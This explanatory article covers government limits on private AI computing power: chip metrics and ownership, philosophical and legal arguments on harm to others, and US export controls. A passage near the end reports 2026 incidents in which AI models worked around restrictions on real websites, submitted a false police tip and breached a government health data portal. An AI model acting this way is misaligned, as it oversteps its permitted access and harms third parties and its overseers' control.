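# Government limits on private computing power for AI: export controls, thresholds, licences and the case from harm to others

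## Training hardware: what it is, how it is measured and who holds it

Government limits on private computing power are laws that restrict who may buy, rent, own or run the chips used to build artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field call computing power "compute", and private compute is whatever individuals, companies and other non-state bodies own or rent. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Montana, by contrast, has passed a law to protect private computing. Supporters of limits mostly justify them by pointing to third-party harm, meaning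 harm to people who neither take part in an activity nor agreed to its risks. The strength of that argument depends partly on physical facts about the hardware, starting with how much of it a powerful AI system needs.

### Training a model and running one

Current AI models consist of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the output. The developer can then copy the weights and put the model to use. During this second stage, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed while the model turns questions into answers.

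The compute needed for a training run grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A frontier run takes thousands of chips, while running one copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen. Running models for users, known as inference, still takes a lot of compute when a company serves a billion people. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to serving users and the rest to research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Training and inference can run on the same chips, so an official can't tell from the number of chips in a building whether anyone there is training a model.

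Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done in parallel. An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic, and Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference. The largest training runs would take a single chip thousands of years, so developers split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Developers usually keep a cluster in one place because distance slows the exchange.

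### Units and a conversion table

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. The speed of a chip or cluster is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Laws use both measures, which are easy to confuse. A slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.

American export rules use another measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP). Epoch AI defines it as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on; the export rules express the result in trillions. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100 scores about the same on 8-bit numbers. The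 measure is useful because a seller can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format.

Analysts compare whole fleets of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. This ratio compares rated speeds and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect performance, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates, for example, that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

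Converting chips into training compute takes one more assumption, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs

989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year.

The table extends this to larger numbers of chips. Its price column multiplies the number of chips by $27,000 to $40,000, the range a dealer was quoting for a single H100 in October 2026. *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a price guide that the consultancy IntuitionLabs has since updated, reports this range.

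| H100s | Price of the chips | FLOP in a year | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27,000–40,000 | 1.25 × 10²² | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years | 8,000 years |
| 8 | $216,000–320,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 16 | $432,000–640,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | $20–30 million | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
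| 100,000 | $2.7–4 billion | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A standard server holds eight chips. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached 100,000 by September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 20 years, or 750 H100s about five months. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records by mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months.

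The times in the table are cautious estimates. They would be about 2.5 times shorter with the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their own cost estimates. The prices leave out servers, networking and buildings, so anyone starting from nothing would pay more. Newer chips also cost more apiece. IntuitionLabs lists Nvidia's B200 at $30,000 to $50,000, and in August 2026 server makers were pricing a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest chips at about $8 million, according to The Signal (2026), a newsletter relaying a report by The Information. But Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025.

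Developers can rent chips instead of buying them. A training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours, and the average rental price on one index in October 2026 was $2.82 an hour. At that price, a run costs roughly $200,000 for 10²³ FLOP, $2 million for 10²⁴, $20 million for 10²⁵ and $200 million for 10²⁶.

### Who holds the chips

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which perhaps 16 million were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip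 Owners Explorer* (2026). The stock has grown a great deal since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the industry's sales up to the end of 2025.

The companies that use AI hardware often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI had the use of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from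 1.0 to 2.5 million.

These five developers probably used less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems for social media feeds, language models from smaller companies, and models for biology, robotics and video. A limit on large holdings of chips would therefore also apply to many businesses that don't develop frontier AI.

There is much less data on universities, small firms and individuals. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that academic compute had fallen far behind industry's, and gave this as one reason computer science professors leave for companies. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, a 2025 Epoch AI study put private companies' share of AI supercomputer capacity at 80%, which leaves about a fifth for governments, universities and everyone else. Small firms mostly rent AI compute by the hour. For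 $10,000, a firm can rent about 3,500 H100-hours, or 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than half of what one H100 does in a year.

Many individuals own a small amount of computing power each. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentator's newsletter. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its Nvidia totals, although some AI practitioners use them. The market doesn't clearly separate gaming cards from AI chips either. The *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which Ekrem Sarı maintains, puts a gaming card, the RTX 5090, in the same group as Nvidia's B200. But a gaming card is slower than an H100, so a hobbyist with one or two of them is near the top row of the table and would need years to reach 10²³ FLOP.

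### Why chips make a point of control

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. They find that compute, unlike the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs, is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by very few firms.

Large clusters are hard to hide. A machine with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building the size of several football fields, with permits and a grid connection. In November 2026 Epoch AI, which has no powers of inspection, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But a builder could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so size alone does not identify an AI cluster. Training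 spread over many small sites would be much harder to detect, if it became practical.

Whoever has chips can deny others access to them by cutting the power or the network connection, or by using the computing time themselves, since two users cannot have the same computing time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed for this reason. Compute is also easier to measure than the talent of a research team, for which nobody has a good unit. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

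The concentrated supply chain may be the property most useful to a regulator. Nvidia's designs made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into the chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Four or five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers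 for each of the dual-use products on the international nuclear control list, compared with one to three companies at some steps of the chip supply chain.

This argument is weaker at small scale. Two eight-chip servers draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out, so a government looking for 16 chips would need sales records or a tip-off. The argument also weakens once training is over. Sastry and colleagues themselves rate a finished model low on detectability, because its owner, or a thief, can copy the weights and run them on a modest number of chips. They add that some narrow but dangerous models may never need much compute. Hardware controls therefore suit harms that only very large training runs could cause, and they have to be applied before or during the run.

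### Where a rule can attach

Lawmakers can regulate the sale, rental or possession of chips, or the training run itself. Their choice affects who carries the burden. At the Colossus 1 data centre, for example, a rule on sales would bind Nvidia, which sold the chips. A rule on possession or rental would bind SpaceX, which owns them, and a rule on training would bind Anthropic, which agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site.

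Sales are the easiest to police because there are few sellers, but a rule on the first sale becomes less effective once the buyer resells. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and cut off suspicious ones, but a rule on rental doesn't cover people who own their chips. A rule on possession covers chips however the owner got them, if officials can find them. A rule on training runs comes closest to the feared harm and leaves the same chips free for other work, but it is the hardest to enforce from outside because someone has to know what the chips are computing.

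Five questions bring out how one such rule differs from another:

1. Which harm to others does it address?
2. Whom does it restrict: makers, cloud companies, owners or developers?
3. Where does the threshold lie, once converted into H100-equivalents or FLOP?
4. What duty does it impose, from filing a report or checking a customer's identity to obtaining a licence or stopping altogether?
5. On what authority does it rest: a statute, an agency's regulation, an executive order or a treaty?

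## Poisons and explosives ingredients: the argument from harm to others

Governments restricted dangerous goods long before AI chips existed, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill used one of those goods, poison, to work out how far such restrictions may go. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that people answer to society only for conduct that damages other people's interests, and that society may punish such conduct if it judges that its own protection requires this. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Under it, only harm to others, or a probability of it, can justify interference, but Mill adds that it does not always do so, a qualification that people who cite him often drop. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, but society accepts this because open competition serves people better in general.

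### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill thinks a law against selling poison mainly burdens the buyer. Trade affects other people, so he accepts in principle that governments may regulate it, and he opposes price controls only because they work badly. But a law that makes a product hard to get raises a question of liberty, because it deprives everyone who wanted it for a proper purpose. On this view, a limit on chips matters mainly because of what would-be users lose, and less because of Nvidia's lost sales.

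Mill accepts that a government may act to prevent a crime, but he worries more about prevention than punishment. Almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so an official could use that fact to restrict nearly anything. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he writes, a ban would be right. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them along with the murderers.

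Among milder measures, Mill approves of a compulsory warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make the product "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer has no prescription, the law may also require a witness. Britain had already had very similar rules for arsenic since 1851.

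The register hardly delays an honest buyer. A murderer can still get the poison, but leaves a record for the police. A register therefore deters only people who fear being caught, and is enough only where society can bear the crimes it fails to prevent. Mill was thinking of individual murders, after which a court could still punish the murderer.

Two of Mill's other examples bear on licences. He would allow special restrictions on a person who has already been violent when drunk, so he does not insist that the law treat every buyer alike. He also treats a tax meant to make alcohol harder to get as a partial ban, because the higher price shuts out anyone who cannot pay it. The same objection applies to a computing licence with a high fixed cost, which a large company could easily afford.

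### The European law on explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are chemical products with ordinary uses that people could also use to make homemade bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the general public from possessing or using restricted precursors, and bars anyone from supplying them to the public.

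EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) describes a ban on the public buying certain substances above a set concentration, measured as a percentage by weight. For a few substances, a member state may license private buyers within a band above that limit. Officials consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and the applicant's background, including any criminal record. If an organisation applies, they also look into the people who run it. No private buyer can get a licence for concentrations above the band. The legislators reasoned that legitimate private use at that strength is negligible, since alternatives achieve the same effect, and that the risk of bomb-making outweighs it.

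A business or farmer who needs a restricted precursor for work can buy it without a licence, but the seller must check the customer's identity, trade and intended use. The European Union regulation includes a standard form in an annex for customers to state the intended use. Sellers must keep these details for 18 months, which creates a record of professional purchases like the register Mill proposed.

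Another list covers substances that anyone may still buy. Sellers of both these and the restricted substances must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, and must also report significant thefts and disappearances. The European Union law's two stated aims are to limit what the general public can obtain and to ensure this reporting.

The five questions that apply to rules on chips have clear answers for the EU's rules on explosives ingredients. The rules aim to prevent bombings. They restrict sellers and private buyers, with a threshold based on a chemical's strength rather than its quantity. The duties range from reports and identity checks to licences and an outright ban. The rules are set out in an EU regulation, which binds people in every member state without further national legislation, although each state sets its own penalties.

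The European Union's earlier rules were more permissive. Its 2013 regulation let each member state decide whether to give the public access to restricted precursors through licences or through registration of sales. The 2019 law narrowed the licences and dropped registration, the option closest to Mill's method. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) gives the purpose of the new law simply as limiting public access. The official reason was that the threat from homemade explosives remained high and kept changing. Mill's reasoning also suggests that a register would not deter a bomber who expects to die in the attack.

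### Nozick on forbidding risks and paying for it

The harm principle sets out which reasons count when making law, but not what a government owes to people who lose by a restriction and would never have hurt anyone. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher and the best-known academic defender of libertarianism, took up that problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, then asks what to do about acts that only risk crossing it.

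Nozick considers three rules for a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the person pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Relying on payment is a problem because people would live in fear, no sum makes up for some injuries, and the person who caused the harm may not have the money. But a society can't forbid every risk either. Nozick points out that mining and railways can endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers. Societies still allow railways because they are valuable enough.

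Nozick finds no fixed value of expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) above which an act should be forbidden, and he concedes that it is hard to imagine any principled way to draw the line. In the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so the tradition has no minimum harm to use as a cut-off. Legislators setting a compute threshold therefore can't get a number from libertarian theory and have to argue from costs and benefits.

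He also notices that risks add up. A single act may be too safe to worry anyone, while thousands of similar acts together are frightening. Society could tolerate some of these acts, so banning them all would be needlessly strict, and somebody has to choose which to allow. With a compute threshold, regulators choose by size, exempting small holders even though their combined risk might be substantial.

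Nozick gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who is banned from driving. The driver might never hurt anyone, but nobody can tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy will turn out harmless. Without a licence, the driver has to pay for taxis. Nozick concludes that society may forbid the driving, but that the people who gain safety must compensate the driver for the disadvantage. His "principle of compensation" covers only losses that leave someone badly off compared with normal life. A manufacturer who must give up a dangerous but profitable process gets nothing, because other ways of making money remain.

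A company barred from the very largest training runs looks like the manufacturer. A small laboratory that has to hand over chips it uses for everyday work looks more like the driver. If it can rent equivalent computing time, as the driver can take a taxi, the principle suggests that the government should pay the rent, or at least buy the chips at a fair price. Nozick admits that much depends on how one describes the activity, since the manufacturer could also be described as just "earning a living". Even so, his test is useful because it draws attention to who would pay when a proposed limit causes losses to people who posed no danger.

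Later in the book, Nozick draws a distinction that matters more for AI. It concerns "preventive restraint", meaning any restriction on people to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights, such as gun control. He thinks the restraint is illegitimate if the feared harm depends on a wrongful decision that the person has not yet made. If the person has started something that may do harm without any further wrongful decision, restraint may be legitimate, provided the restrainers pay compensation. He expects these conditions to leave little room for preventive restraint.

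People who want to limit compute worry about both misuse and accidents. An owner of chips might decide to build a tool for attacks, and in that respect chips resemble guns or poison. A developer with no bad purpose might also train a model that its own staff cannot control. On Nozick's principles, only the fear of such an accident could justify restricting people who have done nothing wrong. A supporter of limits who wants to persuade libertarians should therefore argue from the risk of accidents, even though misuse is easier to explain.

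Some libertarians would reject even the principle of compensation. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for a minimal state fails at every step, and that Nozick tacitly relied on a restricted conception of rights rather than an absolute one. Someone who holds that rights are absolute has no reason to accept that a government may infringe them and then pay compensation. Mill would not have framed the question in terms of natural rights. The principle therefore belongs to a position between these two, although many people who hold neither view would find it fair.

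### Rules beforehand or damages afterwards

A government that fears harm to others can also leave people free to act and make them pay for the damage. Lawyers call this liability. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when this approach does better than rules laid down in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* the following year, identifies four considerations:

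- **Knowledge.** If the people carrying out an activity understand its risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** If they could cause more damage than they can pay for, the threat of damages is too weak.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** The threat is also weak if victims may never find out who harmed them, or can't prove it.
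- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

For AI, the first consideration favours liability, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. The next two favour regulation, at least for catastrophes. The fourth usually favours liability, although lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

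In Shavell's basic model, *x* is the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* is the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so they minimise the same sum and choose the right amount of care. But an injurer with assets *A* can't pay more than *A*. If *A* is smaller than *h*, they minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead and spend too little on care. Economists call such people "judgment-proof", because a court's judgment against them can't recover the full amount.

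An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A developer with $100 million in assets plans a training run that could cause $50 billion of damage to outsiders. The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, and a $5 million safety programme would cut it to 1 in 10,000. The developer is strictly liable, and a court would certainly find it responsible.

| | No precautions | Safety programme |
|---|---|---|
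| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm to others | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $5 million |
| Total cost to society | $50 million | $10 million |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost to the developer | $100,000 | $5.01 million |

The programme saves society a net $40 million. But it costs the developer $5 million and reduces its expected damages by only $90,000, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it. The developer would need assets of about $5.6 billion before the reduction in expected damages covered the programme's cost. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

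Liability also fails to stop projects that should not go ahead. Suppose the run would earn $20 million before any of these costs. It would bring society a net gain of $10 million with the safety programme and a net loss of $30 million without it, yet the developer would still expect to make $19.9 million without the programme. A rule requiring the programme would therefore do better than relying on lawsuits, and better than a ban, which would give up the $10 million gain.

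Shavell lists several other remedies for the judgment-proof problem, including criminal penalties and making a solvent party liable for harm caused by an insolvent one. A cloud company that rented out the chips might be such a party. He also says that a tax based on expected harm works on people with modest assets. In the example, charging $50 million for an unprotected run and $5 million for a protected one would be enough to persuade the developer to adopt the programme. Governments can also require proof of funds or insurance before anyone starts, as Shavell says they have done for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. An insurer would set premiums much like the tax if it could see what precautions the developer took, but if it couldn't, the insured developer would have little reason to be careful. A rule requiring $5.6 billion in assets would bar nearly every small developer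 without affecting the largest companies.

All of these remedies except criminal penalties and the shift to a solvent party require somebody to estimate the probability of disaster in advance, and whether the safety programme is worthwhile depends heavily on that probability. If the unprotected run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the programme is well worth its $5 million cost. It breaks even at about 1 in 9,000. At 1 in 100,000, the developer would spend $5 million to prevent $450,000 of expected harm, and a regulator who insisted on the programme would leave society worse off. Officials can work out the probability of car accidents from past cases, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to do the same.

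### Weil's stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks courts and legislatures could reform liability law instead of abandoning it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that strict liability applies. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

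Weil's most original idea is to let courts use smaller accidents to penalize the risk of disasters so large that no court could ever collect the damages. If a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the developer would pay for the actual harm plus punitive damages that reflect the risk of the catastrophe. Developers would then have a reason to take that risk seriously before a catastrophe happened. The reasoning extends a familiar principle. Shavell shows that if injurers escape liability half the time, courts should double the damages when they do hold one liable. A developer would always escape liability for a catastrophe that left no court to collect, so Weil would have courts charge for that risk when smaller accidents occur.

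Weil's scheme works when warning accidents are common and the developer has a lot to lose. Suppose the weakness that could cause the invented developer's disaster has a 10% chance of first causing a $10 million accident, and that the safety programme cuts this to 1%. To reflect the $50 million of expected catastrophic harm, a court would add punitive damages of $500 million, which would take everything the developer has. The developer now expects to lose $10 million without the programme and $6 million with it, including the programme's cost, so it buys the programme. But if the chance of the smaller accident is only 1%, the expected loss without the programme is $1 million, and the developer again goes without it. If disaster comes without a smaller accident first, there is no earlier case in which a court could award the punitive damages.

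Weil's plan also faces legal objections. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the constitution, and the award in the example is 50 times the damage. The plan would need legislation at the least. Critics can also argue that a jury has no sound way to price a catastrophe that never happened, and that a guess that is too high will drive out useful work. Shavell makes a related point about causation, that a firm that must pay for harm it did not cause may give up production that society wants. Weil answers that the developer did impose the risk, even if the catastrophe never happened.

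Still, Weil's approach has an advantage over a limit on chips. The developer chooses the precautions, so officials don't need to know which ones work. The approach suits large companies, which have assets to lose, but it would change very little for a small developer without insurance.

### Thierer's case against precaution

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that governments should restrict new technologies in advance at all. In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, he argues that people should be free to experiment by default and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. His main argument is that when governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, society loses many of the best possible outcomes, and nobody can point to the people who would have benefited. He also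 thinks that societies learn to handle technologies mostly by using them, making mistakes and adapting. When harm occurs, he would rather rely on courts and existing consumer law.

Thierer applied this to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that worldwide control of AI development would need intrusive surveillance and a concentration of power that is itself dangerous. These harms go beyond the loss of products that are never made. Mill had the same worry about preventive powers, and it applies especially to chips, because an inspector can't learn what a cluster is training without looking at what its owner is computing.

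The worked example supports Thierer on one point. If the true probability of disaster is well below the break-even figure, precaution is wasteful, and officials who answer for disasters but not for missed benefits will tend to overestimate that probability. But his preferred remedies, trial and error and lawsuits, are weakest where the possible damage is greatest. Trial and error only works if people survive the errors, and lawsuits only work if the defendant can pay. Thierer accepts precaution in principle where a harm is demonstrably probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Few people would deny that losing control of a powerful AI could be irreversible and catastrophic. The dispute is over whether it is probable or immediate, which philosophy cannot settle.

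### How far chips resemble poisons and precursors

The European ban on strong precursors relies on the claim that private buyers have almost no legitimate use for them. That claim doesn't hold for AI chips, which do a great deal of ordinary commercial and scientific work. A household can often switch to a weaker chemical, but a laboratory that needs 100 H100s can't do the same work with a few of them in any reasonable time. Chips are more like the poisons Mill discussed, which people want for useful purposes, and his argument against banning such goods applies to chips too. The European rules on identity checks, statements of use and suspicious purchases would be easier to apply to chips than the ban.

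A limit on private compute would also reverse the European law's treatment of professionals. That law restricts businesses less than private buyers because businesses have a demonstrable need and are easier to trace. With AI, professionals are the most likely source of a catastrophe, since only they can afford the largest training runs. A law that copied the professional exemption would restrict hobbyists but exempt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

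The two cases also differ in intent. A seller of precursors can watch for a customer who buys an odd quantity or gives an evasive answer, because a bomb-maker has something to hide. A developer whose model later goes out of control may have had an ordinary business plan and answered every question truthfully. A register therefore helps against misuse but does little against accidents, the harm for which Nozick's argument leaves the most room for regulation. A rule to prevent accidents has to cover how the developer trains and tests the model.

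Events in 2026 gave some evidence that AI development can affect outsiders before a company sells anything. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and in-house work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. In a more serious case, *Information Age* reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.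 The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

These incidents harmed third parties, or at least interfered with them, since the police and the Australian government had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They also weaken the assumption that AI hurts outsiders only when a user decides to misuse it. But the damage was small, and Anthropic called the impact minimal. The number of chips did not directly cause it either. The models had live internet access, which Anthropic then suspended for its internal evaluations. A rule on test conditions would deal with such incidents at much lower cost than a limit on hardware. The incidents support a limit on chips only if models trained with more compute would do much worse things and isolating them during tests would not be enough.

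Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the largest users of compute in the world. Their mishaps are weak evidence about someone with 16 chips, who would need about 20 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. A case for restricting small holders needs a further premise, such as that training methods might improve enough for a small cluster to produce a dangerous model, or that people might combine many small clusters into one large run. The limit in the 16-chip treaty rests partly on the claim that setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. If such a premise is true, Shavell's analysis supports rules in advance more strongly for small holders than for large companies, because people with few assets have less to fear from a lawsuit. If it is false, the argument from harm supports little more than a register like Mill's for small holders, and in Montana, which protects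 private computing by law, the government would have to justify anything stricter.

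## Export controls on computers and AI chips

The main limits now in force on computing hardware are export controls meant to keep powerful computers away from foreign armed forces. The United States was already restricting supercomputer exports for that reason in the 1990s, and those rules had many of the same problems as its later AI chip rules.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

An American company that wanted to sell a fast computer to Russia or China in the 1990s needed a government licence. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Sales to tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and sales there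 needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for possible military buyers. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

Ordinary computers soon caught up with these limits, so the government raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, later to 85,000, and to 190,000 in January 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, which amounts to a doubling about every 15 months. An H100 performs roughly 5,000 times as many operations a second as the 2002 limit, although the two measures weight operations differently.

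The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective in December 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the rules limited single machines, but buyers could link many slower computers that needed no licence into a cluster. Engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff have to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

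But GAO did not want the government simply to lift the limits. Its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Its *Export Controls* (2002) then criticised the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the seventh revision since 1993. Officials had justified the increase with an industry prediction that servers of about that speed would be widely available in early 2002, but by that May only one of the ten companies they named was making one.

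Government agencies also disagreed about clusters. The State Department told GAO that clustering had made the controls unworkable, but an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster couldn't match a single powerful machine. GAO thought the higher limit would give some countries computers they had struggled to build themselves. It added that the United States had been unable to check what many buyers in China did with the machines.

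These disputes were hard to settle because the government had never said clearly which security interests it was protecting at each level of computer speed, as GAO's *Export Controls* testimony pointed out in 2000. Without that explanation, nobody could show that 28,000 MTOPS was a better limit than 190,000, and the limit followed the market. By 2006 officials had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that their reasons for the limit fell short of what the law required.

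### The tests for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the controls on AI chips in October 2022. At first, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

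According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower links between chips. The A800 and H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. This was legal but defeated much of the purpose of the controls, because a developer can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or add more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test.

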